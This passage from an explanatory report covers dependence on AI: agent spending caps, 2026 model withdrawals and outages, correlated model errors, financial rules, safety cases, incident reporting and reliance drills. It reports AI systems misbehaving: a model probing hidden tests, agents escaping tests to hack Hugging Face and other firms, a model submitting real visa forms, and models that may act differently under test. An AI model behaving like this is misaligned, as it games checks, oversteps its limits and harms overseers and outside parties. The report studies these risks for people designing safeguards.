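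**Checkable output.** METR found that when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. Rebuilding an existing program is a good job for an agent because the owner can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. But the agent must not be able to see or change the tests. In one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol included code in its submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. Writing good tests also takes time, and a lot of valuable work, such as choosing a research direction, is hard to verify.

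**Spending caps.** A cap gives the employer a worst case to plan for:

greatest direct loss = daily cap × days until someone notices × number of agents

Ten agents that can each spend $500 a day could misspend at most $35,000 between weekly reviews of the accounts. Daily reviews would reduce that to $5,000 without reducing what any agent can buy. A tight cap stops useful purchases, and no spending cap limits the loss from a contract that the agent has no authority to sign or a lawsuit over something it wrote.

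### The case for delegating more

All these limits have drawbacks, and an employer who sets them too tightly underuses the agent, which Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. According to Princeton University's tracker, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably is unacceptable for work that nobody reviews, such as managing a database. That seems right when a failure destroys data, but too strict when it only wastes a little time.

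Agents can be worth using even at 50% reliability. Suppose a 27-hour task costs $2,160 in staff time. An agent attempts it for $200, an employee spends $160 worth of time checking the result, and staff do the whole task themselves if the agent has failed. The expected cost is:

$200 + $160 + 0.5 × $2,160 = $1,440

This is a third cheaper than not using the agent. On these figures, delegating would be cheaper as long as the agent succeeded more than one time in six.

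The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure and that a failed attempt does no damage. If the check misses a fifth of failures and each missed failure costs $20,000, the expected cost rises to about $3,200 and the firm should do the work itself, even though the agent is just as accurate as before. So an employer deciding how much to delegate should usually worry less about the success rate than about how much harm a failure could do and whether anyone would notice it.

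Employers can also delegate more as they gain experience. To be 95% confident that an agent does serious harm in fewer than one task in 1,000, a firm needs about 3,000 tasks in a row without serious harm. A small firm may not reach that number before the developer replaces the model. It can still start with caps and narrow permissions, raise the limits as the agent's record grows, and lower them temporarily after each update.

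## AI services in 2026: outages, withdrawal and shared failures

Spending caps and narrow permissions protect an employer from an AI agent that does the wrong thing, but not from one that stops working because of a fault or because somebody has ordered the supplier to switch it off. Customers of the largest AI companies experienced both in 2026. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September.

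### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable the two models for all its customers as a result. Its other models kept running.

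Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans lost access too because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

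In June, a legal order required Anthropic to withdraw models, so engineers could not restore service by fixing a fault, as they usually can in an outage. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that firms' continuity plans had not covered a legally required withdrawal that the supplier could not reverse. Buying the models through several cloud platforms did not help, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. Some customers had already lost Anthropic's models for political reasons. Kahn (2026) recalls in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using them after a dispute over military contracts.

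The June order was a mild test of dependence because the models had been on sale for only three days. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose work stopped mid-task, but a firm that had managed with the older Claude Opus 4.8 on Monday could go back to it on Saturday. A year later, the same order would have affected customers who had rebuilt their work around the new models and perhaps forgotten how they managed before.

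Switching to another American supplier would not have guaranteed access to the newest models. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### Three failures on one morning

On Thursday 3 September, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, began to fail within minutes of each other. ChatGPT followed a little over an hour later. The times (Eastern) and explanations below come from Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026).

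| Service | Trouble began | Service restored | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 9:30 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | Infrastructure problems |
| Grok | About 9:30 a.m. | 1:07 p.m. | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT | 10:43 a.m. | 12:55 p.m. | A routing error |

Ticong calculated that all three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage. Outages of one service are common, as Walker (2026) noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway*, but it is unusual for all three to fail together.

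No company has linked the failures, and nobody has confirmed a shared cause. Claude and Grok could have failed for the same reason, because Anthropic rents computers from SpaceXAI. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic agreed in May to use all the capacity of that Memphis data centre. In its apology for the outage, SpaceXAI mentioned "compute partners" without naming them. But if Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs somewhere else, so a shared fault would have had to affect more than one site.

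ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reported speculation by users on X that ChatGPT failed because people who could not use Claude or Grok had moved to it. This would explain the delay, but OpenAI gave a different cause. ChatGPT also has far more users than the other two, so overloading it would have required a large share of their users to move.

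All three services could plausibly be down together by chance if outages were frequent. Suppose each service has one three-hour outage a month, always during the 50 busiest hours of the week. By chance, all three would be down together about once in 145 years. If each had such an outage every week, it would happen about once in two years. Chance is a less likely explanation for the Claude and Grok outages starting so close together. Even with weekly outages, only about one Grok outage in 300 would begin within five minutes of the start of a Claude outage. Those two outages probably shared a cause, although people notice coincidences and forget the many mornings without one.

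Two earlier outages at OpenAI are better explained. On 23 July, according to OpenAI (2026), network maintenance at an outside provider went wrong and disrupted traffic in one region. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defences against attacks disrupted it again. Two days later, engineers released a configuration update that was incompatible with the version of an internal service already in use, and people could no longer log in to ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex. According to OpenAI's account of that outage (2026), engineers undid the update in under an hour and tried to block it, but a bug stopped the block from working and an automated system reinstalled the update. Both times, automation that was supposed to protect or maintain the service caused the second failure.

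### One update and 8.5 million computers

The most damaging recent failure of this kind came from cybersecurity software, not an AI model. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks. The update required Falcon to read 21 pieces of data, but Falcon had only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, the whole computer crashed.

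CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had stopped about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, which models such losses for insurers, estimated that the outage directly cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

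A spare server didn't help if it ran Falcon too. Repairs were slow because a computer that crashes whenever it starts can't download a fix. Staff had to go to many of the machines, restart them in a special mode and delete the file.

AI companies can recover faster because they run the models on their own or rented computers. OpenAI undid its bad update for every customer at once on 25 July. But the customers couldn't speed this up, and a company that has lost permission to offer a model can't restore it at all. CrowdStrike had sent its update to everyone at the same time, but has since begun releasing such updates in stages, as driverless-car companies can with new software.

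### What people do without AI

Most people can wait out a three-hour outage, so the September failures are weak evidence of how much they depend on AI. But some institutions already treat AI as basic equipment. Duke University's IT staff used a status page, *AI* (Duke OIT, 2026), to track the September failures as a fault in a campus service.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to give up language models for four working days. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. They wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

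Most of them coped by doing less, or by working more slowly or less well. They went back to search engines and found thinking of keywords surprisingly tiring. They underestimated how long tasks would take, and the English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. One student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Others put work off until the study was over. Several disliked asking colleagues for help because they expected to be a nuisance, but two found people more helpful than the models.

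Participants also reported benefits, saying they understood their work better and felt it was really theirs. Some realised they had been handing over tasks central to their profession.

Putting work off can get people through four days without AI, but not four months. These participants also knew when their access would return. One student said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. The study therefore probably missed the worst losses, which fall on people who have no old method to go back to. It is also too small to show how common these reactions are, and the researchers did not measure how much work people got done.

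OpenAI cut off Italian users' access to ChatGPT for four weeks in the spring of 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal who used GitHub, a site for sharing code. They compared the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries to remove the effect of anything that happened in all three, such as the Easter holidays. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italian programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Less experienced programmers lost the most output.

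Kreitmeir and Raschky had earlier studied the same ban, comparing the four days before it with the four days after. They found no significant change in overall output, and less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues reply that software projects take longer than four days, so a short study will miss most of the harm. That is a reasonable explanation for the overall difference, since people can finish half-done work before they need help again. It explains less well why less experienced programmers gained in one study and lost in the other.

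The 6.4% drop in output is an average over all programmers, including those who had never tried ChatGPT, which was then four months old. If a fifth of the programmers used it regularly and accounted for the whole drop, their output fell by about a third. Programmers now give models much larger pieces of work, so a ban of the same length would probably reduce output more.

### Why a second supplier may not help

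A firm that can't let its work stop may sign up with a second AI company. But Ticong points out that an application built for one company's model won't switch to another unless somebody has programmed it to beforehand.

The second obstacle is common causes. If each supplier is down for a share *p* of the time, and a share *β* of those failures comes from a cause that stops both, then:

chance that both are down = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

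The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. When *p* is one in 1,000, a modest amount of sharing makes a very large difference.

| Arrangement | Chance that nothing works | Time without AI per year |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1 in 1,000 | 8.8 hours |
| Two, fully independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 32 seconds |
| Two, with 10% of failures shared | About 1 in 10,000 | 53 minutes |
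| Three, with 10% of failures shared by all | About 1 in 10,000 | 53 minutes |
| Two, with 1% of failures shared | About 1 in 91,000 | 6 minutes |

The second supplier is still worth having because it cuts the lost time by nine-tenths, but the third adds almost nothing. A firm would gain much more by finding a second supplier that shares less with the first. Two AI companies may rent the same data centre, use the same network provider or answer to the same government. In November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. Nobody outside these companies can say what *β* is, since they publish the causes of only some outages, often in a single sentence.

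### Models that make the same mistakes

A firm can also use a second model to check the first one's answers. This protects against errors rather than outages, and it too works best if the two models fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's experiment shows how wrong that assumption can be for ordinary software. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) describes how students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran every version on a million inputs. Most were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

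Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. The programmers had not copied one another, and their mistakes often differed in detail. Professionals might have made fewer mistakes than students, but it is less clear that their mistakes would have been more evenly spread.

Language models have more in common than those students did, since their makers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same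 company, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

Some of this similarity may come from errors in the tests' answer keys. If the key is wrong, two excellent models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. This would affect the best models most, because they make few real mistakes. The trend among top models may so be weaker than it looks, though faulty keys can hardly explain why models from the same company resemble each other.

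Models can be useful checks on each other even when their errors are strongly correlated. Suppose two models each get 500 of 10,000 four-option questions wrong, and a firm accepts an answer only if both give it. If their mistakes were independent and random, the firm would accept about eight wrong answers. Now suppose the second model gets 40% of the first model's 500 wrong questions wrong too, and that the two give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. The firm would accept 120 wrong answers, about three-quarters fewer than if it used one model, but far more than the eight that a manager who assumed independence would expect. Looking up a figure in the original database would often be a better check than asking another model.

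### What financial regulators require

Financial regulators have detailed rules for this kind of dependence, because a bank that can't make payments quickly causes trouble for everyone else. The British rules start with the service and not the technology. A firm has to:

1. identify its important services, such as card payments;
2. set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption that would be tolerable;
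3. map the people, systems and suppliers that the service depends on;
4. show that it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible conditions.

A bank that uses an AI model to check payments for fraud might set a tolerance of four hours for interruptions. Even with no fallback, it would have stayed within that limit on 3 September, when the longest of the three outages lasted 3 hours and 37 minutes. If the check had needed Fable 5, the bank would have exceeded the limit in June by more than two weeks. To set a tolerance, a firm has to work out how long it could manage without the service, which is more useful than asking how often the supplier fails.

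A single bank can't see how many others depend on the same supplier. Britain therefore lets the Treasury designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators can then set requirements for them directly. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, imposes duties on financial firms and provides for oversight of critical technology suppliers. The first EU list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

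Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that many firms have not connected these rules with their AI. One team checks whether a model is accurate, fair and well documented, another plans for disruptions, and the two rarely share a list of what the firm uses. A model can therefore be entirely trustworthy and still be a fragile dependency, because an important service relies on it and nothing could replace it.

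Shelby recommends that firms ask, for each use of AI, how much the service depends on the model and what would happen without it. Another model may be able to replace it, the service may be able to continue in a reduced form, or there may be no alternative. One of his examples is a bank that replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the rules. Even if the model works better, the bank can no longer fall back on the rules when the model is unavailable.

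Shelby also insists that a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control". Many firms say that people will take over if the AI fails, but people can do this only if the firm still employs enough of them and they practise often enough to do the job.

Staffing a full fallback can cost nearly as much as the AI saves. Suppose a bank receives 5,000 enquiries a day, each employee can handle 50, and a chatbot answers 80% of them. The bank needs 20 people on a normal day and 100 if the chatbot fails. Few banks will pay 80 extra people to be on standby. A bank that employs 40, and gives the extra 20 less urgent work on normal days, could answer 2,000 enquiries a day during an outage. That would be enough if it dealt with stolen cards first and let questions about opening hours wait. Shelby's principle is sound, but the fallback needs to match only the part of the service that can't wait.

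Tolerances measured in hours also miss failures in which the model keeps answering. Shelby imagines a bank that starts to attract a new kind of customer. Its lending model still scores every application on time, but the scores get steadily worse. This failure is silent, like the one on the Royal Majesty. He recommends that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as broken, and test it on cases with known answers. He acknowledges that this is harder when a supplier hosts the model, because the supplier may change it without notice.

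Shelby illustrates these proposals with invented cases, so there is no evidence yet on how much they would reduce disruption. Their advantage is that they use rules that already apply. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has said it does not plan separate rules for AI.

### Open-weight models as a reserve

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. A firm that has downloaded the weights can keep using the model even if the developer's service fails. In 2026, such a model would have been a good backup compared with the others a firm might have had.

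| Reserve | After the June order | During the September outages |
|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same supplier | Opus 4.8 stayed available | Doubtful, as several Claude models had errors |
| Another American company's model | Older models such as GPT-5.5 stayed available | No help for 93 minutes if the firm used only these three services |
| Open-weight model on the firm's own computers | Would have worked | Would have worked |
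| Trained staff | Would have worked, but slowly | Would have worked, but slowly |

Governments have a similar interest in such reserves. France's president warned after the June order that Europeans could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where the mere possibility of the US denying access to GPS led others to build their own systems. They think almost no country could train a leading model, but that running an open one for essential public services is feasible and would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

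The best open models are worse than the best closed ones, but the gap has narrowed. The Chinese company Moonshot released an open model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. British and American government evaluators tested it on a simulated company network that an attacker had to cross in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. That gap is large, but it is on one hard kind of task, and a backup model that only has to summarise documents or sort error logs needs much less ability.

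Running a large open model is also expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, so the model needs at least eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A firm could wait to rent the chips until it needs them, but many other firms might try to rent them at the same time. A smaller open model on a computer the firm already owns may be a better backup, if it can do the few tasks that can't wait.

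Open models carry other risks. Anyone can remove their safeguards, and a buyer may know little about how the developer trained them. Governments may also restrict them. In July 2026, after reports that the US was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, 179 founders and member companies of a technology association wrote to the government to defend access to them. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others separately published a statement supporting open models. If the US restricted both its own closed models and Chinese open ones, countries and firms that used one as insurance against losing the other could lose both. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise keeping lawfully obtained copies of the weights, along with the computers to run them. A stored copy protects a firm if the download site closes, but not if the law forbids the firm to use the model.

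For most firms, a sensible backup would be a second supplier for everyday outages, and a modest open model or trained staff for the few tasks that must continue. Firms also need to test these backups. Ticong suggests removing the main model from a workflow for a while and checking that employees can still complete the same task without asking for new passwords, rewriting their prompts or waiting for an engineer.

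## Designing for dependence: what the cases share and what carries over to AI

The nine cases differ most in who can notice an error and what that person can do about it.

| Case | How the failure rate is known | Main margin | Who can notice an error | Fallback | How errors are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges and airframes | Load tests, material data and flight experience | Safety factor | Inspectors | Closing the bridge or grounding the aircraft | Repairs and new design rules |
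| Airliners | Accident counts and an analysis of each system | Redundant parts | Pilots, if their instruments show it | Flying by hand | Independent investigation, then new designs and training |
| Satellite navigation | Reports of interference, which miss silent errors | Other instruments, where users have them | Anyone with a second source of position | Beacons, radar and landmarks | Users must cross-check |
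| Post Office Horizon | Fujitsu's private error log | Almost none | Fujitsu's engineers | None | A group lawsuit, appeals and a new law, years later |
| Cancer screening | Trials and cancers that appear later | Second reader | The other reader | Radiologists without AI | Follow-up of missed cancers |
| Driverless cars | Crashes per mile, with too few deaths to judge | Limits on where the cars drive | The company, police and other road users | Stopping the car | Software updates and recalls |
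| AI advice | Experiments with known answers | The user's own check | A user who knows enough | Deciding without AI | The user rejects the answer |
| AI agents | Standard tests and company disclosures | Narrow permissions and spending caps | Whoever reads the logs or checks the work | Staff | Undoing the action, if possible |
| AI services | Records of past outages | The time a customer can wait | Everyone, unless the model keeps answering badly | Second supplier, open model or staff | The supplier fixes it |

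People coped best when someone had an independent way to detect an error and the authority to act on it. The worst harm came from systems that appeared to work normally while producing errors. A low failure rate did not prevent such harm, and it sometimes encouraged people to give up the alternatives that would have exposed the errors.

Bloomfield and Rushby classify Air France 447, the 737 MAX crashes, Horizon and the CrowdStrike outage as system failures, in which parts that may each work as specified interact in ways nobody expected. They often trace such failures to designers who draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. For example, a review of Horizon's software alone would have left out the prosecutors.

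### Four families of safety principles

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the engineering literature into four families: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applies the same families to AI.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when airship builders avoid hydrogen. A bank could build a chatbot that only chooses among 300 answers written by its staff. The chatbot might choose the wrong answer, but it couldn't invent a fee. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest using models simple enough for people to read, even if they are less accurate. They don't count adding an explanation to an opaque model as inherently safe design, because the explanation isn't the rule the model actually uses.

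This approach works badly for general-purpose models, whose dangers and benefits often come from the same ability. A model that can find flaws in a program for its owner to repair can also find them for an attacker. Even for driverless cars, a much narrower use, *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) judged inherently safe AI to be far off.

Safety reserves are the factors and margins that engineers add for loads they did not foresee. For AI, Varshney and Alemzadeh describe choosing the model *h* that minimises the largest value of:

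R(*h*, θ) / R\*(θ)

Here θ is a condition under which the model *h* may be used, R(*h*, θ) is the model's expected loss under that condition, and R\*(θ) is the lowest loss any model could achieve there. Suppose a health service has to choose between two models for its city and rural hospitals, and counts every error as equally bad.

| | Error rate in city hospitals | Error rate in rural hospitals | Worst ratio | Average if 90% of patients are in cities |
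|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 2% | 4% | | |
| Model A | 2% | 12% | 3 | 3.0% |
| Model B | 3% | 5% | 1.5 | 3.2% |

Ordinary training minimises average error, so it would favour A. B is slightly worse on average but much safer if the forecast is wrong. If more than one patient in eight turns out to be rural, B also has the better average.

This kind of reserve covers only the conditions designers thought to list, whereas extra steel helps against any heavy load. The term "safety margin" can also mislead, because the 2019 paper on driverless cars uses it for the gap between a model's performance in training and in the open world, so in that paper a larger margin is worse.

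A safe-fail system does no harm when it stops working. A fuse cuts the current, and a dead man's switch stops a train if the driver collapses. The nearest equivalent in AI is the reject option, in which a model passes a case to a person when its confidence is low. A clinic's skin-photo classifier might refer every photo it rates between 20% and 80% likely to show cancer.

Varshney and Alemzadeh explain why this can fail on unusual cases. Models are usually least confident where their training examples of two categories overlap. Far from any training example, a model may give a confident answer based on almost nothing. If the clinic trained its classifier only on adults, it might rate a mark on a baby's skin 2% likely to be cancer and never refer it. Varshney and Alemzadeh would send every rare kind of case to a person, however confident the model is. Human review takes time, and a machine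 that acts in milliseconds can only stop instead. Stopping may also do harm, for example if the machine is a car in front of an ambulance.

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system's core design, such as training, warnings and audits. A hospital might have a doctor audit 50 randomly chosen AI-drafted letters a month. If 5% of letters are bad, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one, but if 1% are bad, the chance is only 39%. The doctor also has to recognise the bad letter. These safeguards therefore depend on people staying alert and knowledgeable, and what staff learn about one model's mistakes may not apply to the next model.

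### Reporting and investigating incidents

In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the FAA generally doesn't fine or suspend people who report an unintentional violation within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The NTSB investigates accidents separately. It does not regulate airlines, and courts can't use its conclusions in claims for damages.

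AI companies still largely decide for themselves when and how to disclose incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months after its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test.

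California requires leading developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. But all three states define such incidents so narrowly that no agent's escape from its test environment has clearly qualified. The European Union requires reports of "serious incidents" without undue delay, though it is unclear whether the term covers a hack that injures nobody.

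The gap showed when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident fell below their reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did report it to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI also let METR investigate, but GovAI says the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered. The NTSB, by contrast, doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash. A bipartisan bill in Congress would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, November 2026).

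In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA filled part of the gap with the voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a control incident as a serious action that nobody told an agent to take and that breaks its operator's limits or weakens human oversight, even if nobody outside is affected. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, because those have a different cause.

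Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives an example that seems relevant. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them. A rule that counts only deaths or large losses would exclude this case, although the same behaviour could do real damage on another website.

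Near-miss reporting is probably the most useful part of aviation's system to copy, because serious AI accidents are still too rare to reveal many patterns. A developer that runs millions of agent tasks could produce thousands of near-misses, so it needs a way to rank them by severity, but the three agencies leave standard severity scores to future work.

Getting companies to report candidly is harder. As Hoefer points out, a report that records what failed and when engineers knew about it helps other developers, but it also helps anyone suing the company. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and honest reports. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, so that companies don't judge themselves. Aviation has a similar combination. Without the investigations, the public would get too little in return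 for the legal protection.

Rules for leading developers would still miss many incidents, because a developer may never see what goes wrong when people run its model on their own computers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists as future work how to divide responsibility among developers, the firms that deploy their models, and users.

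### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim precise enough to be proved wrong and breaks it into smaller claims, each backed by evidence. Reviewers then look for the weakest part.

Suppose a clinic wants AI to draft replies to patients' routine emails, with a doctor approving each reply. The clinic's main claim is that a dangerous reply will reach a patient at most once in 100,000 emails.

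| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| At most one draft in 2,000 contains a dangerous mistake | Doctors graded 20,000 drafts and found 10 such mistakes | A new version of the model |
| Doctors catch 98% of those mistakes before sending | Tests with deliberate mistakes | Real mistakes that are harder to spot |
| The emails resemble those in the test | Staff remove urgent or unusual emails first | Patients who describe an emergency casually |

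If one draft in 2,000 contains a mistake and doctors miss 2% of mistakes, as the first two claims state, one draft in 100,000 has a mistake that goes uncaught. If doctors catch only 80% of mistakes, the rate is one in 10,000, ten times what the clinic claimed. The estimate of how often drafts contain mistakes is also uncertain, since ten mistakes in 20,000 graded drafts could come from a true rate nearly twice as high.

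Bloomfield and Rushby, who prefer to surround a model with simpler guards, would rely on the model as little as possible in such an argument. If the clinic assumed that one draft in 100 was dangerous, doctors would have to catch 99.9% of the mistakes. Since they probably couldn't, the clinic would need another guard, such as ordinary software that blocks any draft mentioning a drug dose.

Safety cases can also become paperwork that confirms what everyone already believes. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for so long must be safe. A clinic should therefore ask someone with no stake in the project to look for flaws in its safety case, and should reopen the case whenever the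 model or its use changes.

### Fallback exercises and reliance drills

A fallback exercise tests whether people can manage without the system. The clinic could switch off the AI for a morning without warning the doctors, and record how long they took to notice, how many emails they answered and which tasks nobody could do. The US agencies also recommend drills for AI incidents. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government cybersecurity, argues that response plans and checklists need realistic exercises to reveal their gaps.

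Switching off the AI doesn't show whether doctors notice its mistakes. For that, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, proposed deliberately adding mistakes to the AI's advice. Their procedure would work like this in the clinic:

1. Investigators choose a mistake that is small but could harm a patient.
2. They assess the risk, arrange for the software to block the faulty email if a doctor tries to send it, and let doctors suspend drills in an emergency.
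3. They insert the mistake into about one draft in 1,000.
4. They check afterwards for harm, including anxiety among staff and excessive suspicion of the AI.
5. They tell doctors who missed the mistake, and offer training or change the procedure if many did.

Companies already do something similar when they send employees fake scam emails. Airport X-ray machines also insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags to test the staff watching the screen.

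A reliance drill measures the share of errors that a check catches, which is the quantity people most often forget when they decide whether checking is worthwhile. But measuring it takes many drills. To be 95% confident that doctors catch at least 98% of mistakes, the clinic would need 149 drills in a row without a miss. At 500 emails a day, that would take 298 days. One failed drill is also weak evidence about a doctor, since someone who catches 80% of mistakes will fail one drill in five.

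Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A doctor who misses a planted mistake may not know the right answer, in which case she needs medical training more than a warning about AI. The planted mistakes could also make doctors more alert, which would be good for patients, but the catch rate measured in the drills might then fall after the drills stopped.

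Nobody has yet shown that the drills work. Hunter and colleagues suggest testing them in a one-hour session with at least 150 medical students, split into groups with no AI, ordinary AI, and AI plus one or two drills with feedback. This could show whether feedback changes behaviour immediately, but not whether the effect lasts through months of routine work. For nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

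Organisations can also test people and AI together before deployment. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) recommend reporting separately how people do when the AI performs well, moderately and badly, because an average can hide rare disasters. They found that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from its mistakes, so a hospital can't ensure recovery just by giving the tool to senior staff.

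### Where the engineering analogy breaks down

Engineers learned from bridges and aircraft that stayed in service for decades. The final report on Air France 447 came three years after the crash, and its lessons still applied to the same type of aircraft. A developer may replace an AI model several times in three years. The failure rate measured on an old model may not apply to its replacement, though lessons about training methods or permissions may remain useful.

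A general-purpose model also has no settled operating range, because its users keep finding new tasks for it. The organisation that deploys it can impose one by restricting what the model can do, what it connects to and how far its failures can spread, and by keeping a way to undo its actions. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, calls this bounded deployment. For example, an electricity company could let a model recommend maintenance but not operate switches. These limits protect the company only if staff don't quietly use the model for other work or approve its recommendations without reading them.

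An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, as some ordinary machines have. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The company's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model might learn such behaviour without anyone intending it. Testers can make their tests more realistic and compare the results with logs from real use, but they can't be sure that a capable model doesn't distinguish the tests from real use.

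The hardest difference to design for is that an AI may be more capable than its supervisors. Roebling's inspectors could test steel wire without knowing how to make it, by pulling on a sample until it broke. Supervisors may have no comparable test for a research plan from an AI that is better at research than they are. They also have to contain agents that may be better at finding security holes. The US agencies tell developers to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

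### What AI makes easier

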